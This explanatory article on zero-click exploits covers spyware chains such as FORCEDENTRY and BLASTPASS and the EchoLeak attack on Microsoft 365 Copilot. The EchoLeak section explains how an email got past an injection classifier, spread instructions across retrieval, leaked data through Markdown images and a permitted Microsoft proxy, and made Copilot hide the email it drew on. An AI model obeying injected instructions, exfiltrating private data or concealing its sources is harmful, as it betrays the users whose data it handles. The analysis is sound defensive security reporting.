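# Zero-click exploits, from phone spyware to AI assistants

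## What makes an attack zero-click

A zero-click attack is an attack on a device or account that succeeds without the victim opening, clicking or approving anything the attacker sent. The term became widely known through phone spyware, above all Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. In 2021, Pegasus reached iPhones through a zero-click exploit called FORCEDENTRY. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security applied the term to EchoLeak, an attack in which one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak private data.

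An exploit is data or code that uses a flaw in a system to make it do what an attacker wants. One flaw is often not enough on a modern phone, because many programs that handle outside data run in a sandbox, which limits what an attacker can reach by compromising them. Attackers therefore build an exploit chain, which uses several flaws in sequence, each to get past one defence. *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes a chain of three flaws named Trident. The first flaw, in the iPhone's browser engine, let a web page run the attacker's code inside the browser. The second revealed where the kernel, the core of the operating system, sat in memory. The third let the attacker corrupt the kernel's memory and switch off the check that stops an iPhone from running unapproved software. The chain then installed spyware that could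 record calls, switch on the microphone and camera, and track the phone's movements.

Trident was a one-click attack, which needs a single action from the victim, usually opening a link. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates, received two text messages that promised "new secrets" about torture in the country's prisons if he followed a link. He forwarded them to Citizen Lab instead, where researchers opened the link on their own iPhone and watched it become infected. A broker had paid a million dollars for a similar exploit chain the year before, but this attack failed because Mansoor didn't open the link.

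### Zero-click and zero-day

"Zero-click" describes what an attack requires of the victim, while "zero-day" describes how far defenders have got in finding and fixing the flaw. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a "previously unknown" vulnerability. Google threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, instead count a flaw as a zero-day if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was publicly available, and they found 90 such flaws for 2025. Under Google's definition, a publicly known flaw can still be a zero-day if attackers exploit it before a patch is available.

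Either property can occur without the other. Trident was one-click and zero-day, since Apple had no patch for any of its three flaws when the messages reached Mansoor. Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, built an exploit chain against Google's Pixel 9 that needed no action from the phone's owner. The team had reported both of the chain's flaws to the vendors in June 2025 and published them that autumn, and Pixel phones received patches in January 2026. Using the chain today against a Pixel 9 without those patches would be a zero-click attack but not a zero-day one, because the flaws are publicly known.

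Attacks on a single phone can also show the difference between zero-click and zero-day. Citizen Lab's *The Great iPwn* (2020) reconstructs six infections of an iPhone belonging to Rania Dridi, a journalist at a London television channel. Two of them, on 12 and 23 July 2020, appear to have used the same zero-click exploit, which Citizen Lab calls KISMET. On 12 July Dridi had the latest version of Apple's software, so the researchers judged the attack a likely zero-day. By 23 July Apple had released a newer version that Dridi had not installed, and the researchers could not tell whether the exploit was still a zero-day. It was zero-click on both days because it required no action from Dridi.

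### How a message preview lets an attacker in

Zero-click attacks are possible because software processes incoming data before the user sees it. Some of this processing is unavoidable. A phone has to work out what a message contains before it can show a notification, the first line or a thumbnail, and the code that does this can have flaws like any other code.

Silvanovich (2019), a Project Zero researcher, traced the process on the iPhone. A message in iMessage, Apple's messaging service, arrives as a set of labelled fields: the text, the participants and, for messages with drawings or other extras, a field of packed data. When the message arrives, the program that runs the iPhone's home screen unpacks that field and rebuilds the objects inside it to prepare the notification. At the time, it did this outside any sandbox. The messaging app also unpacks the field, but only after a tap. A flaw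 in the unpacking code would therefore give an attacker a zero-click route through the home screen program and a one-click route through the app.

Silvanovich and a colleague, Samuel Groß, found several flaws of this kind. One involved a type of object that represents a file's contents. The incoming message supplied the file's name and supposed length, and the iPhone never checked that length against the file it loaded. Other code relied on the length being right. If it is wrong, a program can read or write beyond the memory reserved for the data, and an attacker who controls what is written there can sometimes run their own code. All this happens while the phone is still composing the preview.

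Much of the exposed code serves no purpose in messaging. The Pixel chain began with an audio attachment, because Google's messaging app automatically decodes incoming audio to transcribe it. The app accepted every format the phone could decode, including Dolby formats that are used mainly for films and television and that Android phones cannot record. Hardly any genuine message needed the Dolby decoder, yet any stranger with the phone number could reach it. After exploiting a flaw in the decoder, an attacker could use a second flaw, in a hardware driver, to reach the kernel. According to Project Zero, each flaw took less than two days to find, after some weeks of preparation, and turning the pair into a working attack took about eleven person-weeks. The team expects AI features on phones, such as transcription, to widen this exposure.

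Advice not to click suspicious links helps only if a person has a chance to refuse. Mansoor had that chance, but the owner of a phone that decodes a hostile attachment on arrival does not, however careful or expert they are. Beer and Groß, writing for Project Zero in 2021, called a zero-click exploit "a weapon against which there is no defense". That is a fair description of the owner's position at the moment of attack, but it is too strong as a general claim, because manufacturers can build defences. Citizen Lab believed that new protections in iOS 14 had stopped KISMET, and Project Zero could not get the Dolby flaw to work on iPhones because Apple had built the decoder with an extra check on memory limits. Owners can install updates, but these may be slow to arrive. The Dolby flaw had been public for 82 days when Pixel phones got their patch.

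Someone who refuses a link can also keep the message as evidence and forward it, as Mansoor did. Zero-click attacks remove this benefit too. Citizen Lab discovered the attack on Tamer Almisshal, an Al Jazeera journalist, in records of his phone's internet traffic. It had those records because Almisshal already feared a hack and had agreed to let the group monitor the phone's connections. In more than 3,000 hours of monitoring, the phone made 258 connections of one unusual kind to Apple's servers, 228 of them within 54 minutes on 19 July 2020, immediately before it contacted a server that installs Pegasus.

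Spyware moved from one-click to zero-click attacks mostly between 2016 and 2020, though the idea was older. Documentation from 2013 that appears to be NSO's describes a zero-click option for customers, a special kind of text message that made a phone open a link by itself. By the time of the attempt on Mansoor, many newer phones had begun to ignore or restrict such messages. In 2016, Reuters later reported, a company working for the United Arab Emirates bought an iMessage exploit known as Karma, which the country used against hundreds of people over the next two years. In 2019, an attack through WhatsApp targeted about 1,400 users. Amnesty International's *NSO Group tools abused WhatsApp to target human rights defenders* (2019) explains that a target would simply see a missed call. In July and August 2020, government customers of NSO used KISMET to hack 36 phones at Al Jazeera. Links in text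 messages had been characteristic of Pegasus for years, and Citizen Lab warned that without them more abuse would go undetected.

### The user-interaction metric

The nearest thing to an official definition of zero-click comes from the User Interaction metric in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports security response teams, maintains the system. The metric records whether an attack can go ahead "solely at the will of the attacker". The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* sets the value to None if "the vulnerable system can be exploited without interaction from any user", and to Required if success "requires a user to take some action before the vulnerability can be exploited". Other things being equal, None produces the higher score.

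This fits the phone cases well, with one reservation. CVSS rates single flaws, while "zero-click" describes a whole attack, and a chain can be much worse than its parts. Android uses a severity scale of its own, but the Pixel chain shows the difficulty: Android at first rated each of the two flaws Moderate, although together they gave an attacker silent control of the phone. (Samsung rated the Dolby flaw Critical, and Android has since changed its scale.)

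The phrase "some action" is a harder problem because, read literally, it covers anything a user does, even something with no visible connection to the attacker. In version 4.0, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) replaces Required with two values, Active and Passive. Active means deliberate steps involving the attacker's material, such as importing a file in a particular way or dismissing a security warning. Passive means limited, involuntary interaction, such as using a website that someone has altered to display malicious content. The distinction hardly comes up on a phone that decodes messages by itself, but it does with an AI assistant, because the user normally has to ask it something.

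### One question to a workplace assistant

Suppose an employee asks an assistant when the next milestone of a project is due. The language model behind the assistant wasn't trained on the company's correspondence, so the assistant first searches the employee's mailbox and files for passages that seem relevant. It puts these into the model's input before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone who knows the employee's email address can send a message, which becomes one of the documents the assistant searches.

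The assistant is exposed in much the same way as the phone, since it also handles a stranger's data on the owner's behalf. But an iPhone unpacks a message when it arrives, whereas the attacker's email has no effect on the assistant until the employee asks a question that brings it up in the search. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, assume the victim uses the assistant at least occasionally in normal work. They still call the attack zero-click because it needs no user action beyond the assistant's processing of the email.

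Next, the assistant combines its developers' instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved passages into the model's input. The model receives all of this as text, with no reliable boundary between instructions to follow and material to consult. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in content the model reads, such as an email, and the model may follow them. This is called indirect prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral trace the research to 2022, when Perez and Ribeiro described how hostile input could divert a model to an attacker's task or make it reveal its hidden instructions. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form by concealing text on a web page that led a chatbot to override its rules. With this method, an attacker needed access only to something the chatbot would read, rather than to the chatbot itself. Filtering out such instructions is difficult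 because natural language has no strict format that a program could check, as it can with an entry in a database form.

At this point the attacker may have influenced the answer but has gained nothing, since only the employee will see it. The attacker still has to move private data to a place they control, which is called exfiltration, and the way assistants format their answers can make this possible. Many assistants write in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the chat page converts into headings, links and pictures. A Markdown link pairs visible words with a web address. A Markdown image uses almost the same notation, but the page fetches and displays the picture at that address. A web address can also carry data, because the request to the server includes the part of the address after the server's name. An injected instruction can therefore get the model to copy a private detail from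 one of the other passages into an address on the attacker's server.

If the model writes that address as a link, the data leaves only when the employee clicks, and the attack is one-click. If the model writes it as an image, the employee's browser requests the image automatically when it displays the answer. The request itself delivers the data even if no image comes back, though the employee might then notice a broken image.

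Browsers can prevent this by enforcing a content security policy (CSP), which lists the domains from which a web page may load images and other resources. If the attacker's domain is not on the chat page's list, the browser blocks the request and the private detail does not leak. But the policy does not inspect the data inside a permitted address, so it protects the employee only if no server on the list will fetch an outside address on request.

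## FORCEDENTRY: an iPhone attack hidden in an image file

In March 2021 Citizen Lab examined the iPhone of an anonymous Saudi activist and found that someone had hacked it with Pegasus. The researchers re-examined a backup of the phone later that year. *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021) describes 31 files in the backup that had arrived immediately before the infection. Each file name ended in ".gif", the extension for short looping animations, but none of the files was a GIF. Twenty-seven were copies of one small Photoshop file, and each copy had crashed a program that prepares images for iMessage. The other four were PDFs.

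The files matched crashes that the researchers had seen on another phone hacked with Pegasus. Citizen Lab had already named the suspected exploit FORCEDENTRY in August, in a report on nine Bahraini activists. According to Security Affairs' *New zero-click exploit used to target Bahraini activists’ iPhones with NSO spyware*, some of the nine were hacked with FORCEDENTRY or the older KISMET exploit. Citizen Lab sent the Saudi activist's files to Apple on 7 September 2021. On 13 September Apple confirmed that they contained a zero-day exploit and patched the flaw in iOS 14.8, and Citizen Lab published its findings the same day. The flaw, listed as CVE-2021-30860 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, also affected Macs and Apple Watches. The researchers believe that attackers had been using it since at least February.

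Two details tied the attack to NSO Group. The spyware tried to erase its traces from the phone's record of data usage, but it deleted a program's entry from one table and left the entries that referred to it in another. Citizen Lab had seen this mistake only in Pegasus. The spyware also ran a process called "setframed", which had appeared in the July 2020 attack on an Al Jazeera journalist. Citizen Lab had never published that name, so an imitator could not have copied it from the lab's reports. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on its Entity List, which severely restricts American companies' business with it.

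### From a looping GIF to an old PDF decoder

Citizen Lab gave a sample of the exploit to Project Zero, where Beer and Groß analyzed it with help from Apple's security engineers. An attacker needed only the target's phone number or Apple username. Apple wanted GIFs in iMessage to loop endlessly, so a program named IMTranscoderAgent made an altered copy of every incoming file whose name ended in ".gif", well before the phone displayed the message. The program decoded the picture and drew it again as a new GIF, rather than duplicating the file and editing its loop setting.

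Apple's image library, ImageIO, which did the decoding, identifies a file's format from its contents and ignores its name. A stranger could therefore send a file in any of more than 20 formats, label it a GIF and have the phone decode it automatically. Beer and Groß estimate that this exposed hundreds of thousands of lines of code to attack.

The attackers used a PDF that contained an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for compressing black-and-white scans of text. Office scanners once produced many JBIG2 files. Each file is a series of drawing commands. It can store one letter "e" and a list of the places to draw it, instead of storing every "e" on the page. Since the scanned letters differ slightly, other commands can correct each copy by combining its pixels with others using logical operations such as AND and XOR. Apple's decoder came from Xpdf, a PDF viewer with freely available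 source code, so anyone could study it for flaws.

### A sum that wraps round

Before drawing a block of text, the decoder added up the symbols defined in earlier parts of the file and reserved memory for a list of them. It stored the total as a 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 4,294,967,295. Adding one to that maximum gives zero, as when a car's six-digit mileage counter rolls over after 999,999.

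Suppose the total has reached 4,294,967,290 and the next part of the file adds 10 symbols. The true sum is 4,294,967,300, but the decoder keeps only what remains after subtracting 4,294,967,296 (2 to the power of 32), which is 4. This error is called an integer overflow. The decoder then reserves room for four entries and begins to copy in more than four billion. The Dolby flaw in the Pixel 9 exploit chain was similar. Google Project Zero (2026) traced it to code that rounded a huge memory request up past the largest 64-bit number, so it wrapped around to a tiny one.

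The copying in FORCEDENTRY would have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed the program if nothing had stopped it. The attackers prevented this by arranging the phone's memory beforehand so that the decoder's own list of the file's parts sat just beyond the undersized buffer. The first few entries to spill over corrupted that list. When the decoder next checked the list, it found items of the wrong type and skipped them, which ended the copying.

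By then the spill had also reached the record that describes the current page and replaced the page's height with an enormous number. The decoder used the height to confine drawing commands to the page's memory, so the commands could now read and change memory far outside it.

### A computer made of drawing commands

The attackers still had to calculate where programs and data were in memory, because an iPhone randomises their positions. An exploit aimed at a browser can do this in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. JBIG2 has no programming language, so the attackers built a substitute from its commands for correcting letters.

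A JBIG2 pixel is either black or white, so it amounts to one bit, a 1 or a 0. A command that combines two pixels performs a logical operation on two bits, and after the overflow those bits could lie outside the picture. XOR gives 1 if the two bits differ, while AND gives 1 only if both are 1. Used together, they add two one-bit numbers:

| First bit | Second bit | XOR (the digit) | AND (the carry) | Sum in binary |
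|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 01 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

In the last row, one plus one leaves 0 in the right-hand column and carries 1 to the left, giving binary 10, or two. Adding longer numbers takes the same operations in every column, with an extra step to add the carry from the previous column. Sixty-four columns are enough to add two 64-bit numbers, the size an iPhone uses for memory addresses.

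Beer and Groß found more than 70,000 commands arranged in this way. Together they formed a 64-bit adder, a circuit for comparing numbers, and registers to hold intermediate results. The exploit used these to search memory and calculate addresses. The same method could produce any digital circuit, because all digital circuits can be built from NAND gates. A NAND gate is an AND with its result flipped, and XOR with 1 flips a bit. The phone ran this improvised computer while decoding what it treated as a single picture. Beer and Groß rated the exploit among the most technically sophisticated they had seen.

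### Out of the sandbox

Controlling IMTranscoderAgent did not yet give the attackers control of the phone, because the program ran in its own sandbox. In their second post, Beer and Groß (2022) show that the attackers escaped the sandbox without any further memory corruption. The improvised computer only had to make IMTranscoderAgent unpack and run an "expression" hidden in the image data. Developers normally use expressions to filter lists, for example to find names that begin with "t". But since 2007, Apple had also allowed expressions to call other functions in its software, so a long enough expression was in effect a program.

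This expression first deleted the fake GIF that had delivered it, then sent a second expression to CommCenter, a telephony process that programs inside the sandbox could contact. One of CommCenter's functions accepted any type of object, including an expression. Apple had foreseen some of the danger, so an expression that arrived from another process stayed disabled until the receiving code marked it as safe.

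The attackers bypassed this safeguard by wrapping the expression in an object from PrototypeTools, one of Apple's internal libraries. The library's unpacking code marked any expression inside such an object as safe without examining it, and then ran it. CommCenter did not normally load PrototypeTools, so the attackers put a speech-synthesis voice at the front of the message. Unpacking the voice caused CommCenter to load a series of libraries, including PrototypeTools.

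Once running in CommCenter, the expression sent the phone's model and software build to the attackers' server, then downloaded, decrypted and ran the next stage. Beer and Groß could not follow the attack beyond that point. They found it unclear where the features in this escape ended and the vulnerabilities began. That makes the escape hard to defend against, because a check for corrupted memory won't work when each piece of software is doing roughly what its developers wrote it to do.

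### Why BlastDoor did not stop the attack

Apple had recently built BlastDoor to defend iMessage against zero-click attacks. SecurityWeek (2021) describes it as a tightly sandboxed service, introduced with iOS 14, for processing untrusted data in messages. But iMessage made GIFs loop in a separate process, IMTranscoderAgent, which ran outside BlastDoor under looser restrictions. This cosmetic feature let a file sent by a stranger reach the PDF decoder. Marczak and colleagues suspect that NSO developed FORCEDENTRY in response to BlastDoor, after the new sandbox had made KISMET useless.

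The patch in iOS 14.8 fixed the overflow, and Apple then removed much of what had made it useful to attackers. iOS 15.0, released a week later, moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor. In October, iOS 14.8.1 limited the formats that IMTranscoderAgent could open on phones still running iOS 14. Apple also restricted expressions in iOS 15.1 so that they could no longer create or destroy objects, and added a check to the library that had marked them as safe.

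Since 2022 iPhone owners have also been able to turn on Lockdown Mode, which limits features an attacker could exploit and so reduces the amount of code that a stranger's message can reach. It makes the phone somewhat less convenient to use, but Citizen Lab urges people at risk from spyware to turn it on.

In September 2025, Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement, an always-on memory protection for the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains that the phone gives each small block of memory a secret tag that differs from those of neighbouring blocks. A program must present the right tag to use a block. If a write runs past the end of one block into the next, the tags don't match, so the processor stops the write and the system can shut the program down.

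FORCEDENTRY began with an overflow from one block of memory into its neighbours, an error that memory tagging is designed to catch. Beer and Groß warned in 2022 that tagging would have no effect on the sandbox escape, but the attackers could attempt the escape only after the overflow had succeeded. Apple's attack team tried to rebuild several real spyware chains against the new protection and failed every time, though Apple was testing its own product. The company also concedes that an overflow within a single block can still get through. Older iPhones don't have the tagging hardware.

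### BLASTPASS: another misnamed image

NSO's customers were using a new iMessage exploit by 2023. Citizen Lab found it on the phone of someone who worked for a civil society organisation based in Washington, DC, and named it BLASTPASS. Apple patched it on 7 September 2023. In March 2025, Beer explained how it worked in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, using samples obtained with Amnesty International's help.

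The attachment was a pass for Apple's Wallet app, and it contained two pictures with names ending in ".png", though neither was a PNG. The first was in WebP, a format whose decoder built tables in memory before checking that they were valid. A malformed table made the decoder write four bytes beyond the reserved space before the check failed and decoding stopped.

Those four bytes landed in the records the phone uses to manage memory and changed the listed size of one block from 1,536 bytes to 19,968. Once the phone released that block, it treated several neighbouring blocks as free, although they were still in use. The second picture, a TIFF, then overwrote part of that memory. The attackers sent a pass rather than a single image because the phone opens the pictures in a pass one after another.

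Unlike FORCEDENTRY, BLASTPASS ran inside BlastDoor. Other researchers had proposed that the pass diverted the picture to a process outside the sandbox, but the crash logs from the original attacks did not support this. Logs from November 2023, two months after the patch, did show a second route outside BlastDoor. BLASTPASS also did not need a computer made of drawing commands, because the attackers already knew the relevant memory addresses when they built the file. Beer suspects the addresses leaked earlier through HomeKit, Apple's system for smart-home devices.

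The attackers still had to get out of BlastDoor, and they took more care to hide how they did it. The last stage that Beer could examine waited for another iMessage containing a decryption key. Beer never recovered that message, so how the escape worked remains unknown. Beer concludes more broadly that sandboxes force attackers to build longer exploit chains but do not necessarily reduce the amount of code exposed to strangers.

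### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Other companies sell similar tools. In early 2025, a zero-click iMessage attack installed Graphite, spyware from the Israeli company Paragon Solutions, on the iPhones of at least two journalists in Europe, including Ciro Pellegrino of the Italian news site Fanpage.it. Citizen Lab confirmed both cases from traces on the phones.

Pegasus was still in use the following winter. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reports that a zero-click iMessage exploit infected the phone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement, leaving traces from December 2025 and January 2026. Citizen Lab believes that Apple had fixed the flaw by iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025. If so, the attack did not use a zero-day flaw, and an ordinary update would have stopped it, but the phone was running software many months out of date.

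The activist sought help after receiving a threat notification, which Apple sends to people it believes spyware operators have targeted. The SHARE Foundation, which investigated the case with Citizen Lab, has documented at least 14 such notifications among Serbian students, activists and opposition politicians. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (October 2026) reported that Pegasus had also infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students.

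Less is known about attacks on Android. Beer and Groß report that NSO also sells zero-click exploits for Android, but Project Zero had no samples of them in 2021. The team's own demonstrations suggest that an attacker can reuse much of the work from one phone model to the next. In May 2026, the team adapted its Dolby exploit from the Pixel 9 to the Pixel 10, mostly by updating the positions of items in memory (Google Project Zero, 2026).

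Apple sent its most recent large set of warnings at the end of October 2026, to iPhone users in 110 countries. TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026) notes that Apple did not disclose the method of attack or whether any phone had been compromised, so nobody outside the company can say how many of the warnings involved zero-click attacks.

The range of attackers may also be widening. When Apple introduced memory tagging in 2025, it said the only system-level attacks it saw on iPhones came from mercenary spyware aimed at a very small number of people. By November 2026, AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) reported that criminals had begun using government-grade spyware against ordinary users, and that criminal attacks made up most of the detections in a new security report. Detections depend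 on whose phones a company monitors, so they are a poor guide to how common such attacks are. But they do suggest that people with unpatched phones are no longer well protected by being unlikely government targets.

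## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months studying how Microsoft 365 Copilot handles data, to learn whether AI assistants had flaws like those that let attackers take over computers in the 1990s. They found a chain of such flaws, named it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. According to a later case study by Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft deployed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair. It took that long partly because Microsoft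 had to find the right teams and teach them about a new kind of flaw.

The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. No one is known to have used it in a real attack. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure. Microsoft's description of the flaw is one sentence long, and Reddy and Gujral worked from published material without reproducing the attack. The technical details therefore come almost entirely from Aim, mainly from Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025).

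### From the inbox to the model

The email first had to get past Microsoft's XPIA classifier, a filter for detecting indirect prompt injection before it reaches the model. (XPIA stands for "cross-prompt injection attack", Microsoft's name for the technique.) Aim got past it by writing the email as if its instructions were meant for the employee. Office emails often contain requests, so a filter can't block everything that sounds like an instruction. It has to judge whether a request is meant for a person or a machine, which may not be clear from the text. Ravia adds that developers have few good examples of real attacks to train such filters on, while attackers can vary the topic, tone and language at will.

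Copilot's search also had to retrieve the email. Aim did not know exactly how that search worked, but many RAG systems convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and treat the numbers as coordinates. They convert the employee's question the same way and retrieve the passages nearest to it. A short email on one subject occupies a single point, so only questions close to that subject will retrieve it.

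An attacker can cover more of the space by sending many emails, or one long email that the system splits into many passages. Ravia calls both methods RAG spraying. Aim used a long email with sections on common workplace subjects, such as staff leave, and repeated the attacker's instructions in each one. Whichever section matched the employee's question would carry the instructions into the model's input. Ravia reports that this worked for questions on various topics but gives no success rate.

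The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its input and write it into a web address. That input could include the whole conversation so far, any emails, files and chat messages that Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's and organisation's names. In the attack that Ravia describes, the attacker could reach only the company documents that Copilot had brought into the conversation. But the attacker did not need to know in advance what they contained, because the model selected the information to steal.

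### From one click to none

Copilot removed links to outside addresses from its answers before the user could click them, but its filter missed a less common way of writing links in Markdown. The usual format puts the address directly after the visible words, while the one the filter missed puts a short label there and gives the address elsewhere in the text, like a footnote. Aim now had a working exploit chain, but it still needed one click from the user.

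Markdown images come in the same two formats, and the filter missed the second one too. Browsers load images automatically, so an image could have removed the need for a click, but the chat page's CSP blocked the request to the attacker's server.

However, the CSP's list of permitted domains was long and included whole groups of Microsoft addresses. Aim searched these for a service that would pass a request on to an outside server. It first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and documents, but an attack through it would not have been zero-click, because the employee would have had to accept an invitation to a site run by the attacker.

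Aim then found a Microsoft Teams service that needed no invitation. If a request to this service contained an outside address, the service fetched whatever was at that address. The employee's browser, correctly enforcing its policy, requested an image from the permitted Microsoft server, which then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen data.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls the Teams address an open redirect, meaning one that sends a browser on to any other address an attacker chooses. Ravia describes a different mechanism, in which the Teams service made the request to the second address from Microsoft's server, where the browser's policy does not apply. With a redirect, the browser would have had to make that request itself, and Ravia says it would not have done so while expecting an image.

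Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, which could have exposed the attack afterwards by leading the employee to the email. Aim included an instruction not to mention the email, and the model followed it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

### The dispute over "zero-click"

Gruss told Goldman that Aim had found "the equivalent of the ‘zero click’ for mobile phones, but for AI agents". In Ravia's account, the email has no effect until Copilot retrieves it to answer a question. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* also says that the attack starts when the victim asks about something the email covers. Goldman's article instead describes Copilot as scanning a user's emails in the background, which makes EchoLeak sound very close to a phone exploit. That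 would mean the attack ran soon after the email arrived, much as FORCEDENTRY ran when an iPhone received a file.

Some descriptions of EchoLeak are therefore too strong. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that it worked without "any user interaction whatsoever". The Hacker News (2025) also reports that the attack needs no user interaction, but then lists the user's question among its steps.

Programmers argued that June in an online discussion about whether to call the attack "zero-click". One commenter said an attack cannot be zero-click if the user has to start a chat, and another suggested "low interaction" instead. A third replied that the term refers to interaction with the attacker's material. On that view, asking Copilot a question is like logging in to a computer or opening a browser, which the attack depends on but the user would have done anyway.

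The third commenter has the better argument, because the main use of the term is to tell people whether caution would protect them. An employee could have ignored every suspicious email and still triggered EchoLeak by asking Copilot about annual leave. The victim never opens, clicks or approves anything the attacker sent, so the attack meets the usual definition. EchoLeak is still less dependable than a phone exploit, because it relies on the employee asking Copilot a question. If the employee rarely uses Copilot or asks about other subjects, Copilot may never retrieve the email, and the attacker cannot choose when it does.

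The kind of action an attack needs from its victim matters more than the number of actions. *Reprompt*, by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that began with a single click on a link. Varonis stresses that this attack, unlike EchoLeak, did not require the user to enter a prompt. However, a careful person might refuse to click the link but would have no reason to avoid asking Copilot about work.

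### What the question does to the score

Microsoft accepted the zero-click description in its severity rating. A CVSS score comes with a vector, a line of abbreviations showing the rating for each factor in the score. In the vector for EchoLeak, Microsoft set User Interaction to None. It also rated the attack as easy to carry out over a network without an account, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on data integrity.

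NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* make it possible to work out what the score would have been if Microsoft had counted the employee's question. The formula combines one number for the damage and another for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. The damage comes to 4.717 in either case, since the question does not change what leaks. Exploitability is the product of a constant and four weights, the last of which is 0.85 if the attack needs no user interaction and 0.62 if it does:

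- None: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × **0.85** = 3.887
- Required: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × **0.62** = 2.835

Microsoft also judged that the flaw could cause harm beyond the vulnerable component itself, which CVSS calls a change of scope. In that case the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08 and rounds the result up to one decimal place:

- None: 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3
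- Required: 1.08 × (4.717 + 2.835) = 8.16, which rounds up to 8.2

Counting the question would have lowered the rating from Critical to High. A separate assessment in the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, lowered the score by more. It also set User Interaction to None, but recorded no change of scope and no effect on integrity.

| Assessment | Score with interaction "None" | Score with interaction "Required" |
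|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 9.3 (Critical) | 8.2 (High) |
| National Vulnerability Database | 7.5 (High) | 6.5 (Medium) |

The two published scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 and 7.5, differ by 1.8 points, while the question of whether the attack needed a click accounts for about one point in either assessment. The disagreement about the attack's effects is therefore more useful for judging how serious it was.

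The Passive value in version 4.0 probably fits EchoLeak best, since neither None nor Required describes it well. Tenable, a security company, gives a routine login as an example of Passive, and asking an assistant an everyday question is a similar kind of action.

Microsoft has set User Interaction to Required, not None, for at least one injection flaw in Copilot. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's rating of the flaw, which affects several mobile apps, including Copilot's, and has a score of 7.1. Permiso, another security company, describes what appears to be the same problem: hidden instructions in an email made Copilot add a fake security alert to its summary. A victim would have to ask for the summary and then act on the alert, so the rating is weak evidence that Microsoft now counts a question alone as user interaction.

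### How new was EchoLeak?

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. Willison responded on the day of the disclosure that it was an extended version of a prompt injection attack already seen in a dozen products. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 14 cases of data theft from AI systems between April 2023 and February 2025, 13 of them before Aim's report to Microsoft. The affected products included ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and an earlier version of Microsoft Copilot. The companies fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the system. This left the model as likely as before to follow a stranger's instructions.

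Ravia replies that in the earlier attacks, either the user had to direct the chatbot to the hostile material or the attacker could steal only a narrow range of data, and that EchoLeak had neither limit. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* covers an attack that had both, on GitLab Duo, the assistant of a service for storing software code. Omer Mayraz, who disclosed the attack in May 2025, hid instructions in a public software project, and the user had to ask Duo to analyse that project. In Mayraz's example, the instructions also named the private code changes that Duo should fetch. EchoLeak's victim did not have to direct Copilot to the email, and its attacker did not have to know which data to ask for.

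That is an advance for an attacker, but whether EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack depends on the definition. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has found many flaws of this kind, commented online as wunderwuzzi23. He accepted the label for EchoLeak, but he would apply it to any attack that works when someone uses a normal feature, such as asking for a summary of a web page. By that definition, he wrote, researchers had been finding zero-click exploits in the major AI apps for more than two years. Aim's claim to be first holds only under a narrower definition, in which the victim doesn't point the assistant at the attacker's material at all. Rehberger considered the use of the less common Markdown format the noteworthy part of the attack.

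### The lethal trifecta and "LLM scope violation"

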